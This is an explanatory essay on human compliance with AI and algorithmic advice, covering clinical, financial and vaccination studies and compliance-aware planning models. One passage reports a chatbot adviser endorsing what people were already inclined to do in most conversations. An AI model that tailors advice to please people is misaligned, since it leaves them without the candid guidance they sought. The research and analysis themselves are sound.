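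One likely reason is that the AI fitted its advice to the person. When Maier and colleagues put the donation question to the model directly, it gave away the full £97 in all 20 attempts. In conversation, it suggested an average of £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers, and endorsed what the person was already inclined to do in 87% of conversations. An adviser like this can have a very high compliance rate while barely changing what people do.

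Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Do People Follow AI Advice?* by fixing the advice in advance. They asked 400 South Korean employees to divide a hypothetical pension among eleven products, with a bonus that depended on performance. Each participant then saw one of two AI-generated portfolios, one cautious and one aggressive, and could revise their own. About 37% of the difference between the two recommendations showed up in the final portfolios. Because the AI portfolios were randomly assigned, that figure excludes whatever participants would have chosen anyway.

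Few participants followed or rejected the advice outright. Of all participants, 81% revised their portfolios, and nearly all of these moved towards the recommendation, covering about half the distance. The mixture of recommended and baseline policies that Grand-Clément and Pauphilet use doesn't describe these people well, since most of them ended up between the two. Such a compromise may be sensible for a pension, but it isn't possible when a driver has to choose between two evacuation routes.

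Adding a short explanation made no detectable difference in the pension experiment. However, *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch et al., 2026) cites an experiment in which people seldom adopted an AI's moral advice when its justification was bad. Both findings could be true if people don't need a reason for advice that looks sensible but do notice a bad one. In the paper's own study, 992 people asked a chatbot for relationship advice on five consecutive days. Their views of its competence and usefulness changed mainly with repeated use, whether or not the chatbot was personalised. Compliance measured after one conversation may therefore be a poor guide to compliance over longer use.

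### Doctors and wrong advice

Professionals can ignore good advice from AI and still follow bad advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports on 16 primary care clinics in Kenya, where clinicians could ask GPT-4o to comment on their notes during a consultation. They did so in 47% of consultations over three months in 2024, and use rose in nearly all the clinics. A panel of doctors then reviewed 1,469 of these cases.

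In 62% of cases, the clinician changed nothing after reading the AI's advice. A panel judged that the AI had made a harmful recommendation in 115 cases and that clinicians had acted at least partly on 67 of these (58%). Clinicians acted on only 22% of the advice that could have removed a risk from their original plan. Follow-up found no patients harmed by the AI's advice.

Clinicians may have followed harmful advice more often than helpful advice because it was sometimes easier to follow. The panel's definition of helpful advice required the clinician to change a risky plan, but some harmful advice endorsed a mistake already in the notes, so a clinician could "follow" it by doing nothing. Agweyu and colleagues found that most of the recommendations in the most serious category were omissions of this sort rather than new errors. The study had no comparison group, so they couldn't tell how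 many of the mistakes would have happened without the AI.

A randomised simulation, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, compared consultations where doctors could see the AI's diagnosis with consultations where it ran hidden in the background. When the AI was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong answer 57% of the time if they could see its diagnosis and 40% of the time if they couldn't. Much of the apparent obedience therefore came from doctors and the AI finding the same cases hard. The 17-point difference might be an effect of the advice, but with about 50 cases in each group it might also be chance.

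Compliance rates are more informative when they count only cases where people and the AI start out disagreeing. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed ear images, saw the AI's diagnosis and could then change their answer. Their first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 of 1,300 assessments, and they switched to the AI's in 79% of those. Professors switched 66% of the time and senior residents 84%. The AI was very accurate on these images, so switching usually helped: 96% of the diagnoses were right when clinicians accepted its answer, and 32% when they rejected it. With a less accurate AI, the same willingness to switch would lead to many more wrong diagnoses.

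### Algorithm aversion

Many researchers once expected the main problem to be getting people to listen to algorithms. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to rely less on an algorithm than on human judgement even when the algorithm performs better. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey described it in 2015 in people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) lists other examples of people resisting algorithms, from medical and financial advice to joke recommendations.

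Other experiments have qualified this. Choi and colleagues cite studies in which people preferred algorithmic to human judgement, and others in which people resisted algorithms less when they kept some control over the final decision. Having that control may help explain why so many of Choi's own participants moved towards the AI's portfolio, since they were free to move only part of the way. Luettgau and colleagues saw no sign of aversion, although they didn't compare the AI with a human adviser. Maier and colleagues made that comparison and found that people thought more highly of the AI than of the human, but gave no more or less money after talking to it. Attitudes to AI are therefore another weak substitute for measuring what people do.

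A planner also shouldn't try to eliminate aversion to algorithms, because people who trust an algorithm more may also follow its mistakes. Behzad and colleagues asked 272 people to guess whether someone earned more than $80,000 a year, some of them with help from an AI that was right 80% of the time. People who saw only the AI's predictions got 79% right, slightly worse than if they had copied every answer. Those who also saw a confidence score for each prediction got 82.5% right. Compared with people who saw no scores, they were less likely to follow wrong predictions with low confidence scores, but more likely to follow wrong predictions with high ones.

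## When partial compliance does more harm than none

An estimate of compliance is useful only with information about how the plan performs at that level. A response curve provides this by plotting the outcome of a fixed plan against the compliance level θ. Some curves rise steadily, some stay nearly flat until θ passes a threshold, and some dip, so that intermediate compliance leads to a worse outcome than none.

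Gains are steady when one person's compliance helps by an amount that doesn't depend on anyone else's. Seat belts come close, since wearing one makes a driver safer regardless of how many others do. The all-or-nothing compliance that Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe gives a perfectly straight line. For the head teacher who decides every week whether to take precautions, the curve falls below that line but stays above the baseline.

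A threshold appears when the benefit depends on many people complying at once, as herd immunity does. A dip, where partial compliance does more harm than none, occurs only if partial compliance removes a protection people already had without adequately replacing it, or moves the harm to people whom it hurts more. A city risks a dip if it reopens its schools expecting families to test their children. Closing the schools prevented infections, and testing may prevent far fewer if only a few families do it.

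### Thresholds and clustered refusal

The basic reproduction number of an infection, R₀, is the average number of people that one case infects when nobody is immune. If a share v of the population is immune and people mix evenly, each case infects R₀(1 − v) others. An outbreak shrinks when this number is below 1, which means

v > 1 − 1/R₀

A common estimate of R₀ for measles is 16, which gives a herd immunity threshold of about 94%. South Africa's vaccination advisers, NAGI (2026), use 95% and put the country's coverage with the two measles doses at about 80% and 84%.

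The formula fails when the people who refuse a vaccine mostly meet each other. Suppose 95% of a region is immune to measles. If people mix evenly, each case infects 16 × 0.05 = 0.8 others, and outbreaks die out. But suppose everyone without immunity belongs to a community that makes up a tenth of the region and mixes only with itself. Only half of that community is immune, so each case there infects 16 × 0.5 = 8 others.

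West Texas had an outbreak of this kind in 2025. About 94% of kindergarten children across Texas had received both measles doses in the 2023–24 school year, almost exactly the threshold. The figure was about 82% in Gaines County and 46% in Loop, a small school district there. The formula gives just under one new infection per case for the state, 2.9 for the county and 8.6 for Loop. When the Texas Department of State Health Services declared the outbreak over in August, it had counted 762 cases, including two unvaccinated children who died. Gaines County had 414 of the cases, though it has less than 0.1% of the state's population.

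Much of the county's shortfall came from refusal, since nearly 14% of its schoolchildren had an exemption from at least one required vaccine. The school figures probably overstate the community's coverage because they leave out homeschooled children.

Clusters can also form by age or sex. Japan's 2012–13 rubella epidemic had 16,730 reported cases, although the population as a whole had fairly good immunity. According to *Reconstructing the transmission dynamics of rubella in Japan, 2012-2013*, a pocket of men aged 30 to 49 lacked immunity. The school programme had once vaccinated only girls.

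*Spatio-temporal dynamics, transmission hotspots, and vaccination gaps driving measles persistence in Nigeria* found that coverage with the first measles dose explained only about 2% of the variation in the measles case ratio, while lasting differences between states explained much more. Unreliable coverage figures may account for some of this. But even an accurate national average would be a poor guide, because vaccinating more people in places already above the threshold would raise the average while doing little for the places below.

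### Missed doses

How much missed doses affect a patient's treatment depends partly on the drug. Pharmacologists call a drug forgiving if it keeps working after a missed dose. They measure forgiveness as the time one dose works minus the prescribed time between doses. A woman taking an older progestogen-only contraceptive pill can be up to three hours late before she needs extra protection, while a woman taking a desogestrel pill can be up to twelve hours late. For someone who often takes her pill late, the desogestrel pill is the safer choice even if both work equally well when taken on time.

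As with days of isolation, the timing of missed doses matters as well as their number. Suppose each dose of a daily drug works for 48 hours. A patient who takes it every other day for 30 days has θ = 50% and is always protected. A patient who takes it daily for 15 days and then stops has the same θ but is protected for only 16 of the 30 days.

With some treatments, partial compliance is worse than none on at least one measure. For HIV drugs, that measure is resistance. HIV mutates as it copies itself, and the drugs stop the copying. If a patient takes every dose, the virus has few chances to mutate. Resistant mutants can still arise if she takes no drugs, but they have no advantage over the ordinary virus. If she takes only some doses, the virus keeps copying itself while the drugs hold back non-resistant strains, so resistant strains can take over.

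*Predictors of HIV Drug-Resistance Mutations in a Large Antiretroviral-Naive Cohort Initiating Triple Antiretroviral Therapy* (Harrigan, Hogg and colleagues, 2005) followed 1,191 adults starting treatment in British Columbia and found resistance mutations in 298 of them within 30 months. Patients who collected 80–90% of their prescriptions developed detectable resistance at about four times the rate of those who collected less than 20%. The risk was also higher for patients who collected nearly all their prescriptions but had too little of the drug in their blood, presumably because some weren't taking what they collected.

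A patient at 85% adherence still has reason to continue, because partial treatment can keep her healthier than none. It does make resistance more likely, and she may pass a resistant strain to someone else. The curve also depends on the drugs. Newer combinations built around dolutegravir produce resistance much less often, so changing the prescription can remove much of the dip without changing patients' behavior.

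### How a rubella vaccine can increase birth defects

Rubella is usually mild in children, but a woman who catches it early in pregnancy can lose the pregnancy or have a baby with congenital rubella syndrome, which can include deafness, cataracts, heart defects and developmental delay. Before there was a vaccine, most women had caught rubella as children and were immune by the time they became pregnant. Vaccinating only some babies makes the virus rarer, so children who miss the vaccine are more likely to grow up without catching it, and some then catch it when pregnant. Lambach, Silal and colleagues (2024), in *Report from the World Health Organization's immunization and vaccines-related implementation research advisory committee*, call this the paradoxical effect.

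A simple model shows how large the effect can be. Assume that births balance deaths, people live 60 years on average with the same risk of death at every age, they mix evenly, and the vaccine protects a share v of babies from birth. Let λ now stand for the force of infection, the yearly rate at which someone without immunity catches rubella. Among people the vaccine doesn't protect, a share e^(−λa) are still susceptible at age a. Averaged over all ages, the susceptible share of the population is (1 − v)/(1 + 60λ).

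If rubella persists at a stable level, each case infects one other person on average, which requires the susceptible share to equal 1/R₀. Setting the two expressions equal gives

λ = (R₀(1 − v) − 1)/60

and the number of infections at age 25 is proportional to

(1 − v) · λ · e^(−25λ)

The table gives infections at age 25 as a multiple of the number without vaccination.

| Coverage (v) | R₀ = 10 | R₀ = 4 |
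|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 25% | 1.54 | 0.76 |
| 50% | 1.78 | 0.38 |
| 70% | 1.23 | 0.06 |
| 80% | 0.62 | 0 |
| 90% | 0 | 0 |

With R₀ = 10, vaccinating half of all babies against rubella cuts infections across all ages by 56% but raises infections at age 25 to about 1.8 times their old level. Half of women are still unvaccinated, and those among them who haven't had rubella face less than half the old yearly risk of catching it. These two changes alone would reduce infections at age 25 to 22% of their old level. But an unvaccinated woman is now eight times as likely to reach 25 without having had rubella (19% instead of 2.4%), which more than cancels the reduction. Coverage has to reach about 74% before infections at this age fall below their old level.

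With R₀ = 4, no level of coverage causes a rise. Rubella then spreads so slowly that 29% of women are still susceptible at age 25 without a vaccine, so there is less natural immunity to lose. In this model, a rise occurs only when R₀ is above about 5.4.

The model compares long-run averages, which take decades to settle, and leaves out the sharp fall in infections just after vaccination starts. It also covers only one age. With R₀ = 10 and 50% coverage, infections fall among people under 18 but rise to 2.7 times their old level at age 30, so the effect on babies depends on when women have children. The model also doesn't account for children mixing mainly with other children, changes in birth rates, or the option of vaccinating older children as well as babies.

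### Greece and Costa Rica

In Greece, doctors began giving the rubella vaccine to one-year-olds around 1975, mostly in private practice. The government had no programme to reach most children or to protect young women. *Increase in congenital rubella occurrence after immunisation in Greece* (Panagiotopoulos, Antoniadou and Valassi-Adam, 1999) reports that coverage stayed below 50% throughout the 1980s. Among pregnant women in Athens, the share without immunity rose from 11% in 1980 to 36% in 1990–91.

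A large rubella epidemic broke out in 1993. The average patient was 17, while the average age at infection in the early 1960s was about eight and a half. Doctors confirmed congenital rubella syndrome in 25 babies, or 24.6 per 100,000 births, and at least seven of them died.

This is hard to compare with earlier years because Greece had no surveillance system for the syndrome and recorded only a few cases after large epidemics in 1973 and 1983. Panagiotopoulos and colleagues think it unlikely that a comparable wave of affected babies would have gone unrecorded. Their figure is still low compared with the 80 to 400 per 100,000 births that Lambach and colleagues give for epidemics in places without the vaccine. The case for harm therefore rests on the changes within Greece, especially the shift to older patients. Falling birth rates may have contributed to that shift, since they slow the spread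 of rubella, as vaccination does.

Costa Rica had been vaccinating young children against rubella since 1972, but by 1996 only 46% of people aged 15 to 24 were immune. In a 1999 outbreak, 84% of the 1,083 cases were in people aged 15 to 45, according to CDC's *Nationwide Campaign for Vaccination of Adults Against Rubella and Measles*. *Estimating the burden of congenital rubella syndrome in Costa Rica, 1996-2001* (2007) reports that a search of hospital records found 45 confirmed and 40 compatible cases of congenital rubella syndrome, about 27% of the number that modelling suggested.

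These figures show that rubella had shifted towards people of childbearing age, but not how many babies rubella would have harmed without the vaccine. Lambach and colleagues say only that the paradoxical effect "may have been observed" in the two countries.

Costa Rica responded by vaccinating the adults its earlier programme had missed. In May 2001, health workers went to workplaces, universities, shopping centres and people's homes. Within four weeks they had vaccinated about 1.6 million people, more than 95% of those aged 15 to 39.

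### The 80% condition and its removal

From 2000, the World Health Organization recommended introducing the rubella vaccine only in countries that could reach at least 80% of children. An early model for England had put the necessary coverage at 55%. According to VIMC (2024), a consortium of vaccine modellers, the 80% figure assumed that R₀ was above 8. Countries had to use their measles vaccination coverage to show that they could reach 80%, because the measles and rubella vaccines usually come in one injection.

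By the end of 2023, 19 countries had not introduced the vaccine, and only nine of them met the condition. In *Estimated Current and Future Congenital Rubella Syndrome Incidence with and Without Rubella Vaccine Introduction*, Lebo, Vynnycky and colleagues estimate that those 19 countries had 24,000 of the world's 32,000 cases of congenital rubella syndrome in 2019. In September 2024, the World Health Organization's advisory group on immunisation recommended removing the condition and introducing the vaccine everywhere.

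One reason was that rubella spreads more slowly than the old condition assumed. Recent estimates typically put R₀ between 2 and 3 in Africa, Asia and the Middle East, although it is higher in some places. The other reason was that countries could add vaccination campaigns as a second-best adjustment to low routine coverage. A catch-up campaign at the start reaches children up to age 14, including girls who might otherwise grow up susceptible as the virus becomes rarer. Follow-up campaigns every few years reach young children whom the routine programme missed.

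*Modelling to inform rubella vaccine introduction* (Ferrari, Vynnycky and Winter) used two separate models to compare 17 versions of a rubella vaccination plan in 19 countries. With both kinds of campaign, projected cases did not exceed the no-vaccine level in any year, even if the campaigns reached only 60% of children. With routine vaccination alone, the same was true in 13 countries. In the other six, projected cases fell at first but exceeded the no-vaccine level more than a decade later. Over 30 years, every version was projected to prevent more cases than it caused.

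The no-vaccine level also changes over time. As birth rates fall, rubella spreads more slowly and people catch it later in life, even without vaccination. In one model that Lambach and colleagues reviewed, this alone increased the incidence of congenital rubella syndrome by over 33% in 25 to 30 years. A planner that compared future cases under vaccination with today's case numbers would underestimate the vaccine's benefit.

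A single national threshold also hid large differences within countries. *The impact of sub-national heterogeneities in demography and epidemiology* (Nakase, Brownwright et al., 2024) found that R₀ ranged from 2.6 to 6.2 across Nigeria. The coverage needed to avoid an eventual rise in cases ranged from 0% in some states to 76% in others. For R₀ = 6.2, the simple age model gives a required coverage of only about 26%. Part of the difference is probably because the model's birth rate is roughly half of Nigeria's. More births mean more susceptible children and faster spread.

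With routine vaccination alone, 13 Nigerian states would eventually have more cases, although the country as a whole would have fewer. Matthew Ferrari, one of the modellers, told Penn State that some states could have hundreds of extra cases, but only after about ten years. The states most at risk are in the north, where coverage is lowest. With catch-up and follow-up campaigns, cases don't increase in any state in the model. A plan can therefore leave a country no worse off than the baseline while leaving some of its people worse off, so a planner that promises a compliance-robust plan has to specify whose outcomes the promise covers.

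*Progress Toward Rubella and Congenital Rubella Syndrome Elimination*, the 2026 update by Dahlke, Dautel and colleagues, reports that 179 of 194 countries had introduced the rubella vaccine by the end of 2024. They estimate that cases of congenital rubella syndrome fell from 101,381 in 2012 to 26,859 in 2024, and they expect large gains from Nigeria and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which were due to introduce the vaccine in 2025–26. It is too early to tell whether countries that start below 80% coverage will avoid a later rise in cases, because in the models, the danger is at least ten years away.

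South Africa introduced the rubella vaccine in 2024 and reported 15,100 cases that year. Most cases were in children under ten, and NAGI reports that more than 90% of women were immune, so the outbreak isn't evidence of a dip. Women's immunity is a better warning sign than total cases, which can fall while the danger to pregnancies grows.

The redesigned plan still depends on compliance, but now governments and donors have to keep running follow-up campaigns for decades, and 12 of the 19 countries were fragile or affected by conflict. If the campaigns stop, the dip can return in some countries. But waiting until routine coverage reaches 80% to introduce the vaccine also does harm. Lebo and colleagues project about 1.03 million cases of congenital rubella syndrome in the 19 countries over 30 years without the vaccine, and fewer than 60,000 with the vaccine and campaigns, even at 60% campaign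 coverage. At that rate, each year of waiting means about 30,000 more babies born with the syndrome.

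## Computing recommendations for a known level of compliance

Governments that expected low rubella coverage avoided the dip by changing the plan and adding vaccination campaigns. An AI planner can calculate this kind of change if it knows how often people comply and what they do when they don't. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's January 2026 paper in *Management Science* gives a method that searches directly for the best recommendations at a given compliance level.

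### The modified Bellman equation

The method starts from the mixture introduced earlier, π_eff = θ · π_alg + (1 − θ) · π_base, which models a person who decides at each step whether to comply. Both θ and the baseline policy are known and constant over time.

To solve an ordinary Markov decision process, a planner uses the Bellman equation. It says that the value of a state is the best available total of this week's reward and the discounted value of wherever that leads:

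v(s) = maxₐ q(s, a), where q(s, a) = r(s, a) + λ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · v(s′)

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, and λ is again the discount factor. With partial compliance, the equation becomes

v(s) = maxₐ [θ · q(s, a) + (1 − θ) · q(s, b)]

where b is the baseline action in state s. The recommendation has no effect on the second term, so the planner should still recommend the action with the highest q. Compliance matters because θ has entered v, and v determines what each next state is worth. A state can be excellent for someone who will follow all the later advice and terrible for someone who will follow half of it.

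Grand-Clément and Pauphilet then show that the new equation is the ordinary Bellman equation of a different Markov decision process, with these rewards and probabilities:

r′(s, a) = θ · r(s, a) + (1 − θ) · r(s, b)

P′(s′ | s, a) = θ · P(s′ | s, a) + (1 − θ) · P(s′ | s, b)

In the new process, action a means "recommend a", and the person's response is part of the environment. Any standard method can solve this process. The best plan still gives one definite recommendation in each state, regardless of what happened before.

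This is the new process for the school from the first section, with θ = 0.5 and a head teacher who takes no precautions when left alone.

| State this week | Recommendation | Reward | Chance of few cases next week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few cases | Precautions | 18 | 50% |
| Few cases | No precautions | 20 | 0% |
| Many cases | Precautions | 6.5 | 25% |
| Many cases | No precautions | 8 | 0% |

One standard method is value iteration. The planner starts with a value of 0 for every state, puts those values into the right-hand side of the equation, and uses the results as the values for the next round. In the first round only this week's reward counts, so recommending no precautions looks best, and the values are 20 with few cases and 8 with many. In the second round, recommending precautions with few cases gives 18 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 8) = 30.6, compared with 27.2 for no precautions. With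 many cases, it gives 16.4, compared with 15.2. Precautions now look best in both states, and they stay best as the values rise towards 113 and 98. Because λ = 0.9, each round cuts the largest remaining error by at least 10%, so 45 rounds bring both values to within 1 of the right answer.

In this school, then, low compliance reduces the return and leaves the best advice unchanged. That is true for every θ above zero.

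### A five-state example

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet built a small example, with five states and a discount factor of 0.5, where the best advice does change. They suggest thinking of one state as a new treatment that a doctor isn't used to prescribing. The other labels below extend that idea.

| State | Reward per week | Where baseline behaviour leads | Where the ideal plan leads |
|---|---|---|---|
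| 1. Start | 0 | Usual drug | New drug |
| 2. New drug | 0.1 | Relapse | Recovery |
| 3. Usual drug | 0 | Recovery | Relapse |
| 4. Recovery | 1 | Recovery | Recovery |
| 5. Relapse | 0 | Relapse | Relapse |

Without advice, the doctor prescribes the usual drug and the patient recovers. The rewards of 1 start in the third week, so the return is 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.0625 + ... = 0.50. The ideal plan, which is the best one at full compliance, uses the new drug and then adjusts the dose correctly. This plan earns an extra 0.1 in the second week, worth 0.05 after discounting, so its return is 0.55.

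Suppose the doctor follows the ideal plan 47.5% of the time. She may start the new drug as recommended, then ignore the dosing advice and handle the dose badly. She may also start the usual drug and then follow a recommendation that leads to relapse. Both paths end in relapse, and together they account for half of all cases. The return falls to about 0.27, roughly half of what the doctor achieved with no advice. The ideal plan does worst at this compliance level, and it beats the baseline only when θ exceeds 0.95.

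Part of this collapse comes from the example plan's bad advice in the usual-drug state. Nobody who complies fully ever reaches that state, so the advice there doesn't affect the plan's return at full compliance. Value iteration would have found the right action in every state, including those nobody reaches under full compliance. Correcting the plan so that the usual drug also leads to recovery raises its worst return from 0.27 to 0.40.

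That is still below 0.50, because the main problem remains. The plan leads the doctor into a state that she handles badly alone. A patient on the new drug gains 0.1 at once but loses a recovery worth 1 (as valued in that week) if the doctor ignores the next recommendation. The new drug is therefore worth recommending only if

0.1 > (1 − θ) × 1, which means θ > 0.9

At a compliance level of 0.9 or below, the best recommendation is what the doctor was already doing.

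| Compliance level | Ideal plan | Repaired plan | Compliance-aware plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| 47.5% | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 75% | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 95% | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 100% | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The required compliance level in this example rises above 90% if later weeks count for more, because a relapse then does more harm while the gain from the new drug stays at 0.1. With λ = 0.9, the doctor would have to comply about 99% of the time.

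Partial compliance can also help. In a second version of the example, the fifth state gives a reward of 2 a week instead of 0. The doctor would now make the best choice on the new drug but never starts it, while the plan would make the best choice on the usual drug but never uses it. If she follows the plan half the time, the return is about 0.78, higher than the plan's 0.55 or her own 0.50. Both policies are poor, since starting the new drug and then going to the fifth state would return 1.05, so the gain is weak evidence that humans and AI complement each other. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet note that if either policy is already optimal, mixing can't improve on it.

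### What the model guarantees

In the five-state example, the ideal plan loses at most 0.23 compared with the baseline. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that, for any θ strictly between 0 and 1, this loss can be arbitrarily large in other problems.

The proof uses the same five states and moves λ towards 1, so that a relapse lowers the total return by more and more. With λ = 0.99 and θ = 0.5, the baseline returns 98 and the ideal plan, followed half the time, returns 49. At full compliance, the ideal plan would have gained only 0.1 over the baseline. Repairing the ideal plan's odd feature cuts the loss from 49 to 24, but this loss also grows without limit as λ approaches 1. These losses are unbounded only as totals over a very long future. At θ = 0.5, the ideal plan never loses more than about half of the baseline's return in this example, however close λ gets to 1.

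The compliance-aware plan, by contrast, never does worse than baseline behaviour, because recommending the baseline is always an option. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet also prove that its return never falls as θ rises, because the planner can reproduce a less compliant person's behaviour by mixing some baseline behaviour into its recommendations. The dips in the previous section therefore occur only when the planner keeps the same plan instead of recalculating it for each compliance level.

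Both guarantees concern the average outcome, and both need the model to be right. In particular, the planner must know θ and the baseline, and a wrong value for either can bring the loss back. (The same plan is also the best defence against someone who chooses the most harmful moments to ignore it, as long as her compliance never drops below θ.)

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet conclude that trying to raise compliance is always beneficial, which seems too strong. In the five-state example, raising θ from 0.5 to 0.85 does not improve the compliance-aware plan, which recommends the baseline at both levels. If the city can't or won't recalculate its plan, raising θ from 0 to 0.475 does real harm.

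As θ rises from 0 to 1, the best plan switches only at a finite number of levels and stays the same between them. This is because there are finitely many plans that give one definite recommendation per state, and the return curves of any two either coincide or cross a finite number of times. The ideal plan is always best close enough to full compliance. Most errors in a rough estimate of θ therefore won't change the advice. Errors near a switch also tend to lose little return, because the two plans are nearly tied there. If the planner in the five-state example thinks θ is 0.92 when it is really 0.85, it loses about 0.02.

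Grand-Clément and Pauphilet say that the baseline is likewise an optimal recommendation when θ is close enough to 0. The school is a counterexample. If the head teacher follows even one recommendation in a hundred, recommending precautions is better than recommending nothing, because nothing she does on her own makes those precautions backfire. The mistake may come from the case where θ is exactly 0, when every recommendation is equally good. Low compliance alone doesn't mean that a city has nothing useful to recommend.

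Some problems need no adjustment at any compliance level. If today's action has no effect on tomorrow's situation, as when a clinic treats a series of unconnected patients, the best advice is the best action. This doesn't apply to an outbreak, because infections connect the decisions. The planner can also recommend the baseline, whatever θ is, in any state where baseline behaviour already achieves the best possible value.

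### How much ignoring compliance costs

Besides the worst cases, Grand-Clément and Pauphilet ran two simulations with more ordinary numbers. In the first, a machine passes through eight conditions, from new to broken. A working machine earns a reward of 20 per period, and a broken one earns nothing. Repairs reduce the reward to 18, or to 10 if they take a long time. The ideal plan is to wait through the first four conditions and repair the machine after that.

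In the second simulation, a patient has one of five levels of illness and may die. Higher doses of a drug are more unpleasant but protect the patient better. The ideal plan gives a low dose at the two mildest levels and a high dose at the other three. For each problem, the paper compares the ideal plan with the compliance-aware plan at every θ and records the largest loss.

| Problem | What people do when they don't comply | Largest loss from ignoring compliance |
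|---|---|---|
| Machine | Never repair it | 13.34% |
| Machine | Repair it only once it has broken | 4.01% |
| Patient | Always give a low dose | 6.52% |
| Patient | Always give a medium dose | 0.97% |
| Patient | Always give a high dose | About 0% |

For a given problem, every row has the same ideal plan and range of compliance levels, and only the baseline differs. Changing the baseline changes the loss from 13% to 4% for the machine and from 6.5% to almost nothing for the patient. It also changes how high θ must be for the ideal plan to be best, from 0.82 with a low-dose baseline to 0.51 with a medium-dose baseline and 0.20 with a high-dose baseline. A city with a limited research budget might therefore learn more from studying what people do without advice than from measuring θ more precisely.

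These percentages come entirely from simulation, and the patient model is deliberately stylised, so they can't be used to estimate what a hospital would lose. They suggest that the loss in a typical problem is a few per cent, and that disasters like the one in the five-state example need a particular structure, where one good step leads somewhere dangerous unless a second good step follows.

### When compliance depends on the recommendation

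A single θ doesn't fit the families in the Swiss telephone study, who followed advice to go to the emergency department far more often than advice to see a primary care doctor. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet extend the model to a compliance level θ(s, a) that depends on both the situation and the recommendation. The problem still reduces to an ordinary Markov decision process, and its Bellman equation can be written as

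v(s) = maxₐ [q(s, b) + θ(s, a) · (q(s, a) − q(s, b))]

The planner should choose the recommendation with the largest product of compliance rate and improvement over the baseline. If 20% of people follow a recommendation that would improve the outcome by 10, the expected improvement is 2. If 60% follow one that would improve it by 4, the expected improvement is 2.4, so the second recommendation is better. The exemption for unconnected decisions no longer applies, since this comparison involves only one step.

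The formula assumes that what people do when they ignore a recommendation doesn't depend on what was recommended. This isn't true of Ma and colleagues' simulated drivers, so a planner for people like them needs the whole compliance function.

McLaughlin and Sinchaisri call their more general version compliance-aware reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a system learns a policy from the rewards its actions bring. Compliance in their model can also depend on the person's default action and past experience.

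In this model, a recommendation can only make people more likely to take the recommended action, so if the system knows which action is best, recommending it can't make this week's choice worse. Saying nothing can therefore help only through its effect on later behaviour, for instance if constant advice wears people out or makes them feel micromanaged. In that case, a planner has a reason to keep quiet when people already do well and save its recommendations for decisions they get wrong.

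McLaughlin and Sinchaisri also give a formula for the best recommendation, but it can pick the wrong action. It weighs each action's value by the chance that the person takes it, like the formula above, but uses values from the ideal policy, which assume perfect compliance from the next step onwards. In the five-state example at θ = 0.475, the formula values the new drug at 0.55 and the usual one at 0.50, so the planner recommends the new drug and ends up with 0.40. (Their result requires a baseline that gives every action some chance, but adding a tiny chance of each doesn't change the answer.) The formula is fine for a final decision or when later compliance is nearly certain. Otherwise, the planner should use the values from the modified Bellman equation.

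Their way of breaking down losses is more useful. Let V be the return of the ideal policy and V† the return that people actually achieve with the advice. Then

V − V† = E[Σₜ (V(hₜ) − Q(hₜ, aₜ))]

Here hₜ is the history up to step t and aₜ is the person's action at that step. V(hₜ) is the best return still available at that point, Q(hₜ, aₜ) is the best return still available after that action, and the average is over the paths that people actually take. The total loss is the sum of how much each action reduced the best available return.

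In the five-state example, the repaired plan returns 0.40 at θ = 0.475 against an ideal of 0.55, a loss of 0.15. The doctor fails to start the new drug 52.5% of the time, and each failure lowers the return by 0.05, which accounts for 0.026 of the loss. The other 0.125, more than four-fifths of the loss, arises in a single state, where patients who have started the new drug get the wrong dose.

The breakdown shows the state in which the loss occurs, but not how to prevent it. A planner could try to improve compliance with the dosing advice, or change the advice at earlier steps so that it stops sending patients to that state. McLaughlin and Sinchaisri mention changing the earlier advice, which is the right choice here unless compliance can be raised above 90%.

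### The charging game

McLaughlin and Sinchaisri apply these ideas to data from an experiment that Sinchaisri ran with Philippe Blaettchen. The 490 participants played seven rounds of a game in which they drove an electric car and chose at each exit whether to drive on or stop to charge. Every stop added 30 minutes, charging got slower as the battery filled, and running out of power in traffic added 300 minutes. Players had no advice in the first two rounds and received it in the next three.

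On the shorter route, ideal play takes 1,124 minutes on average, and players without advice took 1,347. They charged too much at the start, to 38% instead of 28%, and too little at a later exit, to 22% instead of 49%. A typical choice at the start lost 58 minutes, while one near the destination lost only 7. Advice could therefore hardly help near the destination, so that is a natural place for the system to give none.

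Some players received precise advice, such as "exit and charge to 45%", while others received broad advice, such as charging for this segment and the next.

| | Precise advice | Broad advice |
|---|---|---|
| Near-ideal choices while receiving advice | 82% | 51% |
| Near-ideal choices afterwards, on a familiar route | 52% | 68% |
| Near-ideal choices afterwards, with new traffic | 47% | 61% |
| Median minutes lost per round while receiving advice | 18 | 67 |
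| Median minutes lost with new traffic | 142 | 89 |

The first three rows, which McLaughlin and Sinchaisri call compliance, are better read as a measure of how well people played. They count any choice within five minutes of ideal, so they include players who would have made that choice anyway and leave out those who followed the broad advice clumsily. In the later rounds, players had no advice to follow.

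On that reading, the results are a reason for caution about the models in this section. Precise advice worked much better while people were receiving it, but they then played worse on their own than people who had received broad advice. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet treat baseline behaviour as fixed, whereas in the game it depended on the kind of advice people had received before. A city whose residents will sometimes be without the system, because the network is down or they have stopped checking their phones, might accept somewhat worse compliance now in return for better baseline behaviour later. The reported figures include no group that played all seven rounds without advice, so they don't show whether precise advice left people worse off than no advice would have.

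Other parts of the analysis are shakier. McLaughlin and Sinchaisri prove an upper limit on how much a planner loses by advising people instead of controlling them. For precise advice in this game, the limit is 256 minutes, but players with no advice lost only 223, so the limit is too loose to be useful. They also report "observed" losses of 223 minutes with precise advice and 267 with broad advice, which are hard to reconcile with medians of 18 and 67.

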